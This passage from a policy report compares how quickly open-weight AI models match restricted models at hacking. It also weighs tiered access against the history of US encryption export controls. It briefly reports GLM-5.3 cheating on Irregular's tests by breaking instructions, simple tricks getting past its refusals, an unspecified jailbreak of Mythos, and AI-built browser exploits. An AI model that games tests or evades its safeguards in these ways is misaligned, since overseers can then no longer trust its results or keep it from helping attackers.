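Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the best closed models managed six or seven. The testers switched off the US models' safeguards, so the table compares ability rather than what a member of the public could get from each model. They also had to estimate Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. The Last Ones has no defenders, so even a complete success shows only that a model can take over a small, badly protected network once someone has given it access.

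### An open-weight model close to Mythos

The next open-weight model closed much of this gap. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights while it did safety work. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on Anthropic's behalf in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, and simple tricks got past its refusals in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to call a free competitor dangerous, but it did not claim that its own model is still unmatched, though it had a reason to.

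Outside tests put GLM-5.3 slightly lower. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses an index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many security tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) lists scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (released in March), and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview (both released in April). Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests. Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in some of Irregular's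 tests, so scores like these also need checking for shortcuts.

Lee and Barry reached Epoch's figure of six to seven months by counting back from October, whereas AISI counted from one model's release to the next, so Epoch's figure is not a sign that the gap had widened since July. GPT-5.4 was only about five months old when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives both kinds of figure for general ability. Moonshot's newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had appeared.

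| Measurement | Open-weight model | Closed model of similar ability | Lag | Counted back from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | Its release |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | Its release |
| Lee and Barry, hacking index | GLM-5.3 | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |
| Raschka, general ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | Release of its weights |

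A model's general ability is a poor guide to its hacking ability. On Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at its release, yet it could not complete a single attack on ExploitBench. Public tests may also overstate the ability of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The analysis also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because people often run them through outside hosting companies, which may serve open-weight models badly.

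Mythos Preview's head start lasted about five months, until a model close to it in capability was free to download. Closed models have since improved, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch's hacking index. Each stronger model gives vetted users a new head start, so an attacker with GLM-5.3 is still well behind them, but this doesn't protect the software that GLM-5.3 can already break into.

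### How rivals catch up

Rivals can reach the same capability by further training a model they already have. SemiAnalysis, a firm that follows the AI industry, reports that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai credits all of the improvement to post-training, the later stage in which developers train a model on particular kinds of task. In about two months, Z.ai went from a model that could not finish any ExploitBench attack to one near Mythos Preview.

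Rivals also use publicly available harnesses. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot ran most of its own tests of that model in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness for programming.

A third route is distillation, in which a company collects a stronger model's answers to many requests and trains its own model on them. This takes less work than discovering good answers from scratch, but it can pass on only what the stronger model's answers show. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on attacks. This is plausible because the public versions of American models refuse to write most attacks, so rivals can't collect those answers to train on. If this explanation is right, access tiers lengthen rivals' lag as well as keeping attackers out.

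On 8 September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended it as a standard technique, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

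The second account fits the evidence on hacking better. Z.ai's claim about post-training does not rule out distillation, since a company could use another model's answers at that stage. But Moonshot found that its own models became better at attacks as it scaled up their training, and they kept most of that skill when it removed the security material.

Rivals also gain time by releasing their models sooner after finishing them. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that American companies hold finished models back for months of testing, while Chinese laboratories keep improving theirs until the last moment and release them at once. On this view, the Americans' private lead is longer than release dates suggest. That lead matters more to governments comparing laboratories than to defenders, who can begin work only once the company grants them access.

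Some rivals are domestic. On 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 came out, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. Raschka found that Ergo's score equaled Fable 5's, but the score measures general ability, so Ergo may be much weaker at hacking.

Even when a model's weights are published, it can be too large for most people to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of studies, includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models of the previous year. If this holds for hacking, anyone with a good gaming PC could run a model as capable as Mythos Preview by about April 2027.

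### Do restrictions send customers to rivals?

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and advertised that businesses anywhere could download it. A Japanese laboratory promoted its own model as free of export control risk, and the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could control their own fate.

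The order gave competitors a sales pitch, but Z.ai could not have built GLM-5.2 overnight, so at most the order influenced the timing and advertising of its release. The rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter began in late 2024, well before any government restricted access to a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser's other examples, such as Singapore's decision to build its national model on Alibaba's Qwen, show a preference for open weights but not its cause.

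Price is a strong competing explanation for why customers switch from American models. In AISI's tests, a long network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. Customers might switch for that saving even if they were guaranteed permanent access to American models. Open weights also let customers keep their data in-house and continue using a model after its provider changes or withdraws it.

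Better evidence would come from customers who switched because a model refused their work or became unavailable. At least one defender has found open-weight models usable. Hugging Face, a company that hosts them, relied partly on such models in July to fend off a break-in attempt by OpenAI models, according to The Decoder. The claim that restriction builds up rivals is therefore reasonable, especially for foreign governments choosing a long-term supplier, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether customers switch because of restrictions or because the rival models are cheaper.

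### Moonshot weakens its own model

Some companies that publish weights have also begun to restrict them. Abdullahi reported in August, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, that Z.ai had delayed GLM-5.3 for safety work. Moonshot went further with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing security material from two stages of training before it published the weights, while keeping the general programming tasks.

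According to Maier, Moonshot measured the effect by giving the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, with the source code and a short hint, and asking for an attack that achieved arbitrary code execution. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0 per cent for the version Moonshot released.

The failure rate doubled, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model still succeeds about four times out of five. This supports Moussouris's view that nobody can separate the dangerous skill from the useful one. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model on security material. All the figures come from Moonshot's own test, and Maier notes that outsiders cannot check them.

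Moonshot said it did not want an open-weight release to be the best hacking model in existence, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also thinks that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. This is close to Anthropic's argument for tiers, except that Moonshot's delay is shorter and ends with everyone having the model. Moonshot's decision to wait also means that the lag behind closed models is partly a choice. If Chinese laboratories routinely waited, defenders would gain time without any American restriction, though a single company could end the delay by declining to wait.

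### What defenders did with the time

By Anthropic's count, partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The case for delay, however, depends on how many of those flaws the software's owners fixed before GLM-5.3 arrived, and on how many users had installed the fixes.

In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). They included flaws in browsers and operating systems, some about 40 years old. These are the developer's own figures, and Glasswing partners may already have known of some of the flaws. Even so, many flaws remained to be found after the partners had used Mythos for four months.

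Repairing flaws can also help attackers, because many projects publish the corrected code before the update reaches users. An attacker can compare it with the old code to work out what was wrong. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. The model built working attacks on six recent versions, for roughly $1,000 each. Anyone who opened a web page prepared by the model could lose files from their computer (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The researchers could not repeat the result on Chrome. They worked offline, and a real attacker would still need to lure people to the page. But for this kind of attack, a flaw becomes easier to exploit once its repair is published, so a rush of repairs gives attackers more to work from until users receive the updates.

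Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has questioned whether the delay was needed. Earlier in the autumn he argued that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". GLM-5.3 had by then been available for over a month with little public evidence of harm. "Black October", a wave of critical flaws in widely used software, followed weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He expects an expensive period of repair but thinks people will muddle through, and he reads reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working.

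Lambert's evidence doesn't show whether the delay helped. Defenders had access to Mythos and similar models for about five months before attackers had GLM-5.3. If little went wrong in September, that head start may have been the reason. Lambert's own explanation is also possible, that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and most criminals are slow to take the others. One year is too little evidence to tell which explanation is right, so supporters of delay should be as cautious about crediting it for a quiet September as Lambert now is about dismissing the danger.

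### PHP and the early leak

One of the Black October emergencies shows how quickly a lead can shrink. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to check PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70 per cent of websites, and found and reported two critical flaws. The project issued emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported that month in *PHP rushes out emergency patches*.

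Word of the flaw had leaked early. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (TechTarget, December 2026) describes the fear that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites. People who report a flaw ordinarily keep quiet until a fix is ready, because a rumour about where the flaw lies saves an attacker much of the search. A capable model makes such a rumour even more useful, because the model can read all the suspect code quickly.

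In the first days, nobody reported the feared mass exploitation, though by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. AI gave the defenders their first lead by finding the flaws, and they nearly lost it because information about the flaws leaked. Vetting had little to do with the leak, since access tiers control only who may use the model. A five-month head start can shrink to a few days for any flaw that someone discloses.

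### How much a delay is worth

A simple calculation shows why the speed of repair matters as much as the length of the delay. Suppose defenders learn of a batch of flaws on the day a restricted model arrives, and repair half of those still open every *h* months. If attackers get an equal model after *L* months, the number of open flaws has halved *L/h* times by then:

**Share still open = 2^(−L/h)**

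If the lag is six months and half the remaining flaws are repaired every two months, attackers would find 2^(−3), or 12.5 per cent, of the flaws still open when the lag ends. If the lag is four months and half the remaining flaws are repaired every six months, they would find 2^(−0.67), or about 63 per cent, still open.

| | Half repaired every 2 months | Half repaired every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
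| **Lag of 4 months** | 25% | 63% |
| **Lag of 6 months** | 12.5% | 50% |

For slow repairers, two more months of delay lower the share only from 63 to 50 per cent. Repairing three times as fast, with no extra delay, lowers it to 25 per cent. Halving the repair time always has the same effect as doubling the lag. An organisation also has far more control over how fast it makes repairs than over when Chinese laboratories release their models.

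The difference is starker for a single victim, because an attacker may need only one way in. If a company's software had five of these flaws, each equally likely to remain open, the chance of all five being closed in time would be 0.875^5, or 51 per cent, in the fast case and 0.37^5, or 0.7 per cent, in the slow one.

The formula assumes a steady repair rate, but the easy repairs come first, and some old devices never get an update. A flaw counts as closed here only when users have installed the repair, which for many products is long after programmers finish it. The formula also treats all flaws as equally dangerous and starts with a fixed batch, whereas better models keep finding more. If defenders learn of *r* new flaws a month, the backlog eventually settles at about 1.44 × *r* × *h*, whatever the original lag was. At 1,000 new flaws a month, that is about 2,900 open flaws for the fast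 repairers and 8,700 for the slow ones.

Finally, the formula assumes no attacker can exploit any of the flaws before month *L*. But skilled attackers were finding flaws long before these models existed, and a few people may get into the restricted model, as the group in April did.

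## Who decides, and by what rules

Even a short restriction helps some people and holds others back, so somebody has to choose between them. In the 1990s, US officials made that choice for encryption. AI companies now make it for their own models, and in June the government made it for Anthropic. Critics of all three have asked for much the same things, and their demands can serve as six tests:

1. *Published criteria.* Applicants can find out in advance what they have to show.
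2. *Reasons.* A refused applicant learns why.
3. *Appeal.* Someone other than the original decision-maker can overturn a refusal.
4. *Equal treatment.* Similar applicants get similar answers.
5. *Independent checking.* Outsiders can examine the evidence for the restriction.
6. *A say for those affected.* People who will bear the costs can object before the decision as well as after it.

A gatekeeper who failed every test might still decide well. The tests are about whether anyone could discover a bad decision and correct it.

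### Encryption policy in closed meetings

A 1987 law made NIST, a civilian agency, responsible for setting the US government's standards for protecting sensitive but unclassified information. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found that the NSA had more influence than the law suggested. GAO's *Communications Privacy* (1993) reports that NIST followed the NSA's lead on certain cryptographic standards, and that the two agencies discussed the choice of ciphers mainly in classified meetings.

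NIST began work on a public-key standard in 1982 and dropped it at the NSA's request. It tried again in 1989 with the NSA's help, aiming for a standard that would verify senders, detect tampering and keep messages private. The version it proposed in 1991 used an NSA algorithm and left out message privacy because of concerns at the NSA and the FBI. The NSA also worked on the key escrow system behind Clipper for more than three years before anyone asked for public comments.

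The NSA could overrule the State Department as well. State had proposed moving mass-market encryption software to the Commerce Department's more lenient list, partly because it thought the software was impossible to control. The NSA objected on national security grounds and won, and companies got the fast route for 40-bit software instead. GAO's findings show the NSA's influence, but GAO did not judge whether the security concerns were valid.

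Thirteen of the 16 members of the National Research Council committee had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified material. Secret details mattered in particular operations but were not central to the arguments for or against the policy. Officials could always say that the full case for the controls was classified, and the cleared members were in a good position to test that claim. The full committee was not hostile to the agencies. According to Reason, it included a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general.

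The committee recommended that Congress and the executive branch make policy through open discussion and under the rule of law. It warned that official secrecy often produces distrust and resistance when a policy affects large parts of the population. It also complained that the government had given an "incomplete explanation" of why it had rejected other options.

Companies were slow to complain in public. Several spoke to the National Research Council committee only in confidence because they feared that criticism might hurt their next licence application. Security officials said they approved nearly all applications, but that figure left out companies that never applied because they had heard in early talks that their product would fail. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 companies ask, officials discourage 40, and 57 of the other 60 get a licence. The official approval rate would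 be 95 per cent, although only 57 per cent of the companies got what they wanted. The committee did not survey companies systematically, and a few firms told it they were fairly comfortable with the system.

### Bernstein and Junger

Phil Karn had only his constitutional claims left, and FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) explains that such a claim was about the only way for any would-be exporter to get a court hearing.

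As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption method whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. He wrote it partly to protest against export rules that controlled encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn data into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. Snuffle showed how to make a cipher out of such a function. The State Department told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish Snuffle abroad, whether as source code, an academic paper or instructions in English. It dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

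Bernstein argued that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission before speaking, which US courts treat with great suspicion. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed. In August 1997, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she barred the government from enforcing the rules against anyone who wanted to use, discuss or publish his program. She suspended her order during the appeal.

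In May 1999, two of three appeal judges upheld her decision. Their reasoning in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) ran roughly as follows:

1. Cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations, so the code is a form of expression.
2. It does not lose protection because it can also make a computer do something.
3. When officials license expression, the law must limit their discretion, set a firm deadline and allow prompt review by a court.
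4. The export rules failed on all three points. Officials could refuse any export they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. The 90-day deadline stopped mattering if they referred a case to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

The judges therefore held that the rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. They called the ruling narrow, did not say that all software is expressive, and gave no opinion on object code. The government had not argued that publishing Snuffle would put the country in direct and immediate danger, a threat that might have justified even a prior restraint.

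Judge Thomas Nelson dissented because he thought encryption code was more like conduct than speech. Most people who receive it want to use it, and few can read it. He accepted that Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but not one that could invalidate the whole scheme.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the May opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government rewrote the rules in January 2000, before that panel reached a decision. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States* still calls Patel's 1997 ruling the leading case on encryption and free speech.

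Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. He also worried that he might not be allowed to admit foreign students to his class, according to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*. Officials told him that four of his five programs needed a licence. A printed chapter of his textbook did not need one, but an electronic copy with the same code would.

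A trial judge rejected Junger's claim, but the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that decision in April 2000. It held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would directly reduce it. The court did not decide whether the export rules met that standard. It sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had just changed.

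The Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected speech, but neither case produced a lasting appellate ruling on whether the government could require a licence to export it. The claim that the courts struck down the export rules because code is speech is therefore only half right.

### Companies as gatekeepers

The first round of Project Glasswing, whose members Anthropic picked itself, would have failed most of the six tests. Axios reported in June that other organisations had spent two months lobbying for access. According to Tech Brew, Anthropic also left out CISA, the US agency that protects critical infrastructure, although the NSA was already using the model. Anthropic may not have been responsible for all the delays in government. *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that agency technology leaders had no clear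 direction from the White House on how to get the model.

Starting with the largest software vendors made some sense, since a repair to a popular browser protects more people than a repair to a rare one. The analyst firm ABI Research objected that this would widen the largest vendors' lead over their competitors. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) raises the more serious problem that models do best on widely used software and worst on things like medical devices, industrial controls and the systems of regional banks. An attacker who knows such a system well could make up for the model's weakness, while the specialists who might have found the flaws first had no access to the model. The essay credits Anthropic with good faith but objects that a private company was deciding alone whose infrastructure to defend first.

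Anthropic has since improved most on published criteria. Its Cyber Verification Program lists the evidence each kind of applicant needs, down to a warning that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. In October, Anthropic also published five factors that can lead to a refusal:

- the nature of the organisation's work
- whether Anthropic can verify who it is
- the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access
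- whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers
- the tier it has applied for.

These are general factors, and Anthropic doesn't promise to tell a refused applicant which one applied. Anthropic says the applicant can try again after seven days with better evidence, but it also decides the new application. OpenAI may be stricter. Its programme's identity check allows no retries or appeals, according to one reply in *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum. A user in the thread was sure that the process had a bug, because the page showed a message to retry and no notice that OpenAI had refused the application.

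Other applicants have been approved quickly. Claude blocked a researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) one morning, and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. Refusal rates by applicants' size and country would be much better evidence than either story.

Existing Glasswing members move into Anthropic's highest tier without a new review for current models. Every newcomer to that tier faces an in-depth review in which the US government takes part. A power company outside the US could therefore meet all the technical requirements and still depend on US officials for access. OpenAI took a more open position in April, when its researcher Fouad Matin told Axios that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity (*OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*). Yet OpenAI also started with a limited group of vetted organisations and researchers, and it was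 not offering the model to US government agencies at the time.

Restricted access also makes the case for restriction harder to check. Anthropic reported that security contractors had agreed with 89 per cent of Mythos's severity ratings in a sample of 198. Schneier on Security points out that Anthropic did not say how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. The security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Lets Claude Mythos Spread Its Glasswings* said this made the slow release look more like marketing than safety. That seems too harsh, since finding a flaw is easier after someone has announced it. But in the spring, few outsiders could run the tests that would have settled the matter. More can now, because individual researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

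People without access have had some influence, but only through public pressure. Glasswing members at first worked under confidentiality terms that some of them had requested. After critics worried that a few large companies were keeping threat information to themselves, Anthropic allowed members to share findings with other firms, government agencies and open-source projects, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

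The companies' motives are probably mixed. Axios noted that selective access let Anthropic and OpenAI keep dangerous abilities from attackers while charging approved customers for them, at a time when both companies were considering going public. Helton, in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares Anthropic's checks to those that banks run on their customers, and he can't tell whether the company wants to prevent harm or to avoid being sued for it. Either aim would lead to much the same checks, except perhaps for an applicant that is useful to society but risky for Anthropic, such as a small hospital group with poor security of its own.

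### Control by letter

In April, Anthropic could say that it was managing its own product. The June order came from a government, and by several criteria it was worse than the encryption rules. Lutnick's letter set no standard and gave no reasons. The order applied to one company, and according to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. His remark does not prove that the Commerce Department acted out of spite, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

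The administration had a serious security case. Nobody could be sure how much further an attacker might take the jailbreak that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence services, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The government could later reverse an order, unlike a successful attack.

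All this is a good reason to act before holding a hearing, but not to go on without a standard afterwards. Lutnick could change his list of approved organisations whenever he liked, so an excluded company had no rule to cite.

### Is access to a model protected speech?

The encryption cases give some support to the argument that it is, but how strong that support is depends on which part of the model a restriction covers.

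- **Weights.** Hardly anyone reads billions of numbers to learn an idea, so weights look more like object code than source code, and the Ninth Circuit judges left object code open. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better claim than a company selling access to them.
- **Requests.** People usually write them in ordinary language. In 1999, the judges anticipated computers that obey spoken commands, and they denied that this should give the government unlimited power to restrain speech.
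- **Answers.** The judges thought Bernstein's English instructions even closer than his code to the core of free speech. An answer from a model may read just like such instructions, but it is unclear whose speech it is, since nobody at Anthropic writes it.

The Bernstein case would do little for foreign users who lost Fable in June, because the judges relied on Bernstein's right to speak, not on a right of people abroad to listen. Anthropic would have a stronger claim, because the judges also said that cutting a speaker off from a foreign audience raises free speech concerns.

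Judge Nelson's dissent is probably the government's best answer, because a customer who asks GPT-5.6-Cyber for a working attack wants a tool more than an idea. But under the Sixth Circuit's approach, the government would have to show that its restriction reduces a real harm. This would be difficult where public models produce the same output, as Anthropic says they did with Amazon's jailbreak. It would be easier for a capability that only Mythos has.

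The First Amendment limits the government, not private companies, so a researcher whom Anthropic turns away cannot use it against Anthropic. For most people outside the tiers, a change in the law or in company policy would matter more than a court victory.

### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Rozenshtein wants Congress to write the rules, as the National Research Council committee wanted it to do for encryption. Dario Amodei had asked for something similar days before the June order.

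In November, Amodei went into more detail in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed requiring leading laboratories to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and a laboratory would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

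David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to suit itself, often with rules that newcomers can't afford. The worry is reasonable, because resident evaluators and repeated assessments would cost a large laboratory a small share of its budget but might put a small one out of business. But the rules would apply first to companies like Anthropic and would let the government stop Anthropic's training. Whether the plan protects the leading companies would depend on details such as the model size at which the duties begin and who pays for the testing.

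The plan would do well on published criteria and independent checking. But it mainly concerns whether a laboratory may train or use a model, and under it a hospital would not learn why Anthropic had refused it access to Mythos. A law about access could borrow from the *Bernstein* opinion and require clear criteria, a deadline for each decision and independent review.

A tiered-access system would also have to make decisions quickly and keep its rules up to date. The National Research Council committee complained in 1996 that some export licences took months or years while companies could agree a sale in days or weeks, and that the rules had not changed significantly for four years. In four years, open-weight models could overtake a restricted one several times. It would make sense for Congress to set the procedure and let an agency update the technical thresholds.

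### The case for discretion

Gatekeepers have good reasons to want some freedom from all this, including speed. Anthropic had to decide what to do with Mythos in April, when no law specified how, and a long consultation would have kept the model from defenders as well as attackers.

Some secrecy is also necessary. If Anthropic published exactly what unlocks its highest tier, impostors would know what to forge. If officials had fully explained the June order, they might have spread the jailbreak. Thieves with a complete list of Glasswing members would know where to look for reports of unrepaired flaws.

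Finally, a company bears some responsibility for its product. If a customer used Mythos to attack a hospital, people would blame Anthropic and might sue it. So it is hard to insist that the company serve an applicant it distrusts just because the paperwork is in order.

These reasons justify quick first decisions and secrecy about dangerous details, but not denying a refused applicant a private explanation or a review by someone who did not make the original decision. The National Research Council committee also showed how to check secret claims. People with clearances looked at the classified evidence and then told the public how much of the argument depended on it. A similar panel could examine a disputed jailbreak, or a sample of the applications that Anthropic and OpenAI have refused.

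| Test | Encryption officials, mid-1990s | AI companies, November 2026 | US government, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Clear for 40-bit software, vague for anything stronger | Detailed at Anthropic, though it keeps the final judgement | None in the first letter |
| Reasons | Often informal or classified | General factors, with no promise of individual reasons | None in the letter; officials gave some later |
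| Appeal | Internal, with almost no access to the courts | Anthropic: a new application after seven days. OpenAI: apparently none for its identity check | A customer sued, but the controls ended a week later |
| Equal treatment | Easier terms for banks and US-controlled firms | Individuals limited to the lowest tiers; Glasswing members skip a new review | One company singled out; all its foreign users shut out |
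| Independent checking | GAO and the National Research Council committee | Some outside testing of models, little of admissions | Tests by a government body, which reportedly found the safeguards strong |
| A say for those affected | Public comment on Clipper, after years of secret work | Lobbying and public criticism | Talks with Anthropic, none with its users |

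## How the encryption controls ended, and how AI tiers might

US officials loosened the encryption controls in several steps between 1996 and 2000, and at most steps they tried to get something in return.

### Concessions, 1996 to 1998

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to the Commerce Department in November 1996. In a memorandum explaining the move, the White House (1996) cited the growing civilian use of encryption and the value of the market to the US economy. Companies had long wanted Commerce's easier rules, but they got less than they had hoped for. According to Diffie and Landau, the staff for the new role came from the State Department, so many people expected little change. Another White House document gave the Justice Department, which includes the FBI, a part in reviewing encryption licences. Under the papers that Clinton (1996)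 issued with *Executive Order 13026*, encryption could also go back on the Munitions List if a new export law made adequate controls impossible.

That autumn the administration also offered to let companies export products with 56-bit DES fairly freely during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop key recovery. In September 1998, three months before the offer expired, the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998) dropped that condition and let companies export 56-bit products without individual licences. EFF's machine had broken a 56-bit key two months earlier. Diffie and Landau call the concession "too little, too late", because by then customers wanted 128-bit keys, which seemed to cost no more to build or run.

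### Allies who would not follow

American controls had little effect if a foreign customer could buy the same encryption from a German or Canadian company, so the administration needed other governments to adopt similar rules. It had little success at the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 1997 guidelines allowed governments to provide for lawful access to keys but did not recommend it.

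The administration did better in December 1998 with the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export control agreement. The members agreed to stop controlling mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, which implied that they would control stronger ones. But each member applied the agreed controls at its own discretion, and some had never restricted encryption exports.

France had been one of the stricter countries. *Encryption Policy and Market Trends* groups it with Israel, China and Russia as places that had regulated the import or use of encryption as well as its export. But in January 1999 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that people in France could freely use keys of up to 128 bits.

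Diffie and Landau attribute Europe's wider change of mind to Echelon, an interception network run mainly by the United States and Britain. An April 1999 report for the European Parliament described how Echelon targeted commercial communications, and many Europeans concluded that the United States was spying for American companies. The report came too late to explain Jospin's decision, although word of Echelon had spread before it was published. It gave other European governments a reason to want encryption that the NSA could not read.

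### The White House gives way

In 1996, members of Congress began introducing bills to loosen the controls. The later versions were called SAFE, for Security and Freedom through Encryption. None came close to having enough votes to override the veto the administration promised, but support grew, and in 1999 a SAFE bill passed all five House committees with jurisdiction over it. On 16 September, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would make much the same changes itself. By acting first, the administration kept the power to rewrite the rules later, which a statute would have limited. Gore was also running for president and needed support in Silicon Valley.

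The administration wanted help for the police in exchange. It sent Congress the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act, a bill setting out how investigators could obtain keys and decrypted text. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* reports that it also sought $80 million for the FBI's technical support centre. An early draft would have let investigators search for keys without telling the suspect at the time, but the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) says the final version left this out. Congress never passed the bill.

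The new export rule took effect on 14 January 2000. It abolished the lists of approved industries and countries, a plan the Electronic Frontier Foundation (1999) had reported in September. A company whose 40-bit or 56-bit product had already been reviewed could now lengthen the keys after certifying by letter that it had changed nothing else about the encryption. US computer companies also no longer needed a licence before their foreign employees in the United States could work on encryption, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000). The June 2026 order against Anthropic revived that kind of restriction on foreign employees.

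Several controls remained, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000):

- Companies had to submit most products for a one-time technical review. They could ship to non-government customers after 30 days unless officials told them otherwise.
- They had to report some exports afterwards.
- They needed a licence to sell anything other than retail products to foreign governments. Internet and telephone companies abroad needed one too if they wanted to use such products in services specifically for governments.
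- They could not export to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan or Syria.
- Programmers could post free source code without a review, but they had to tell the bureau where it was.

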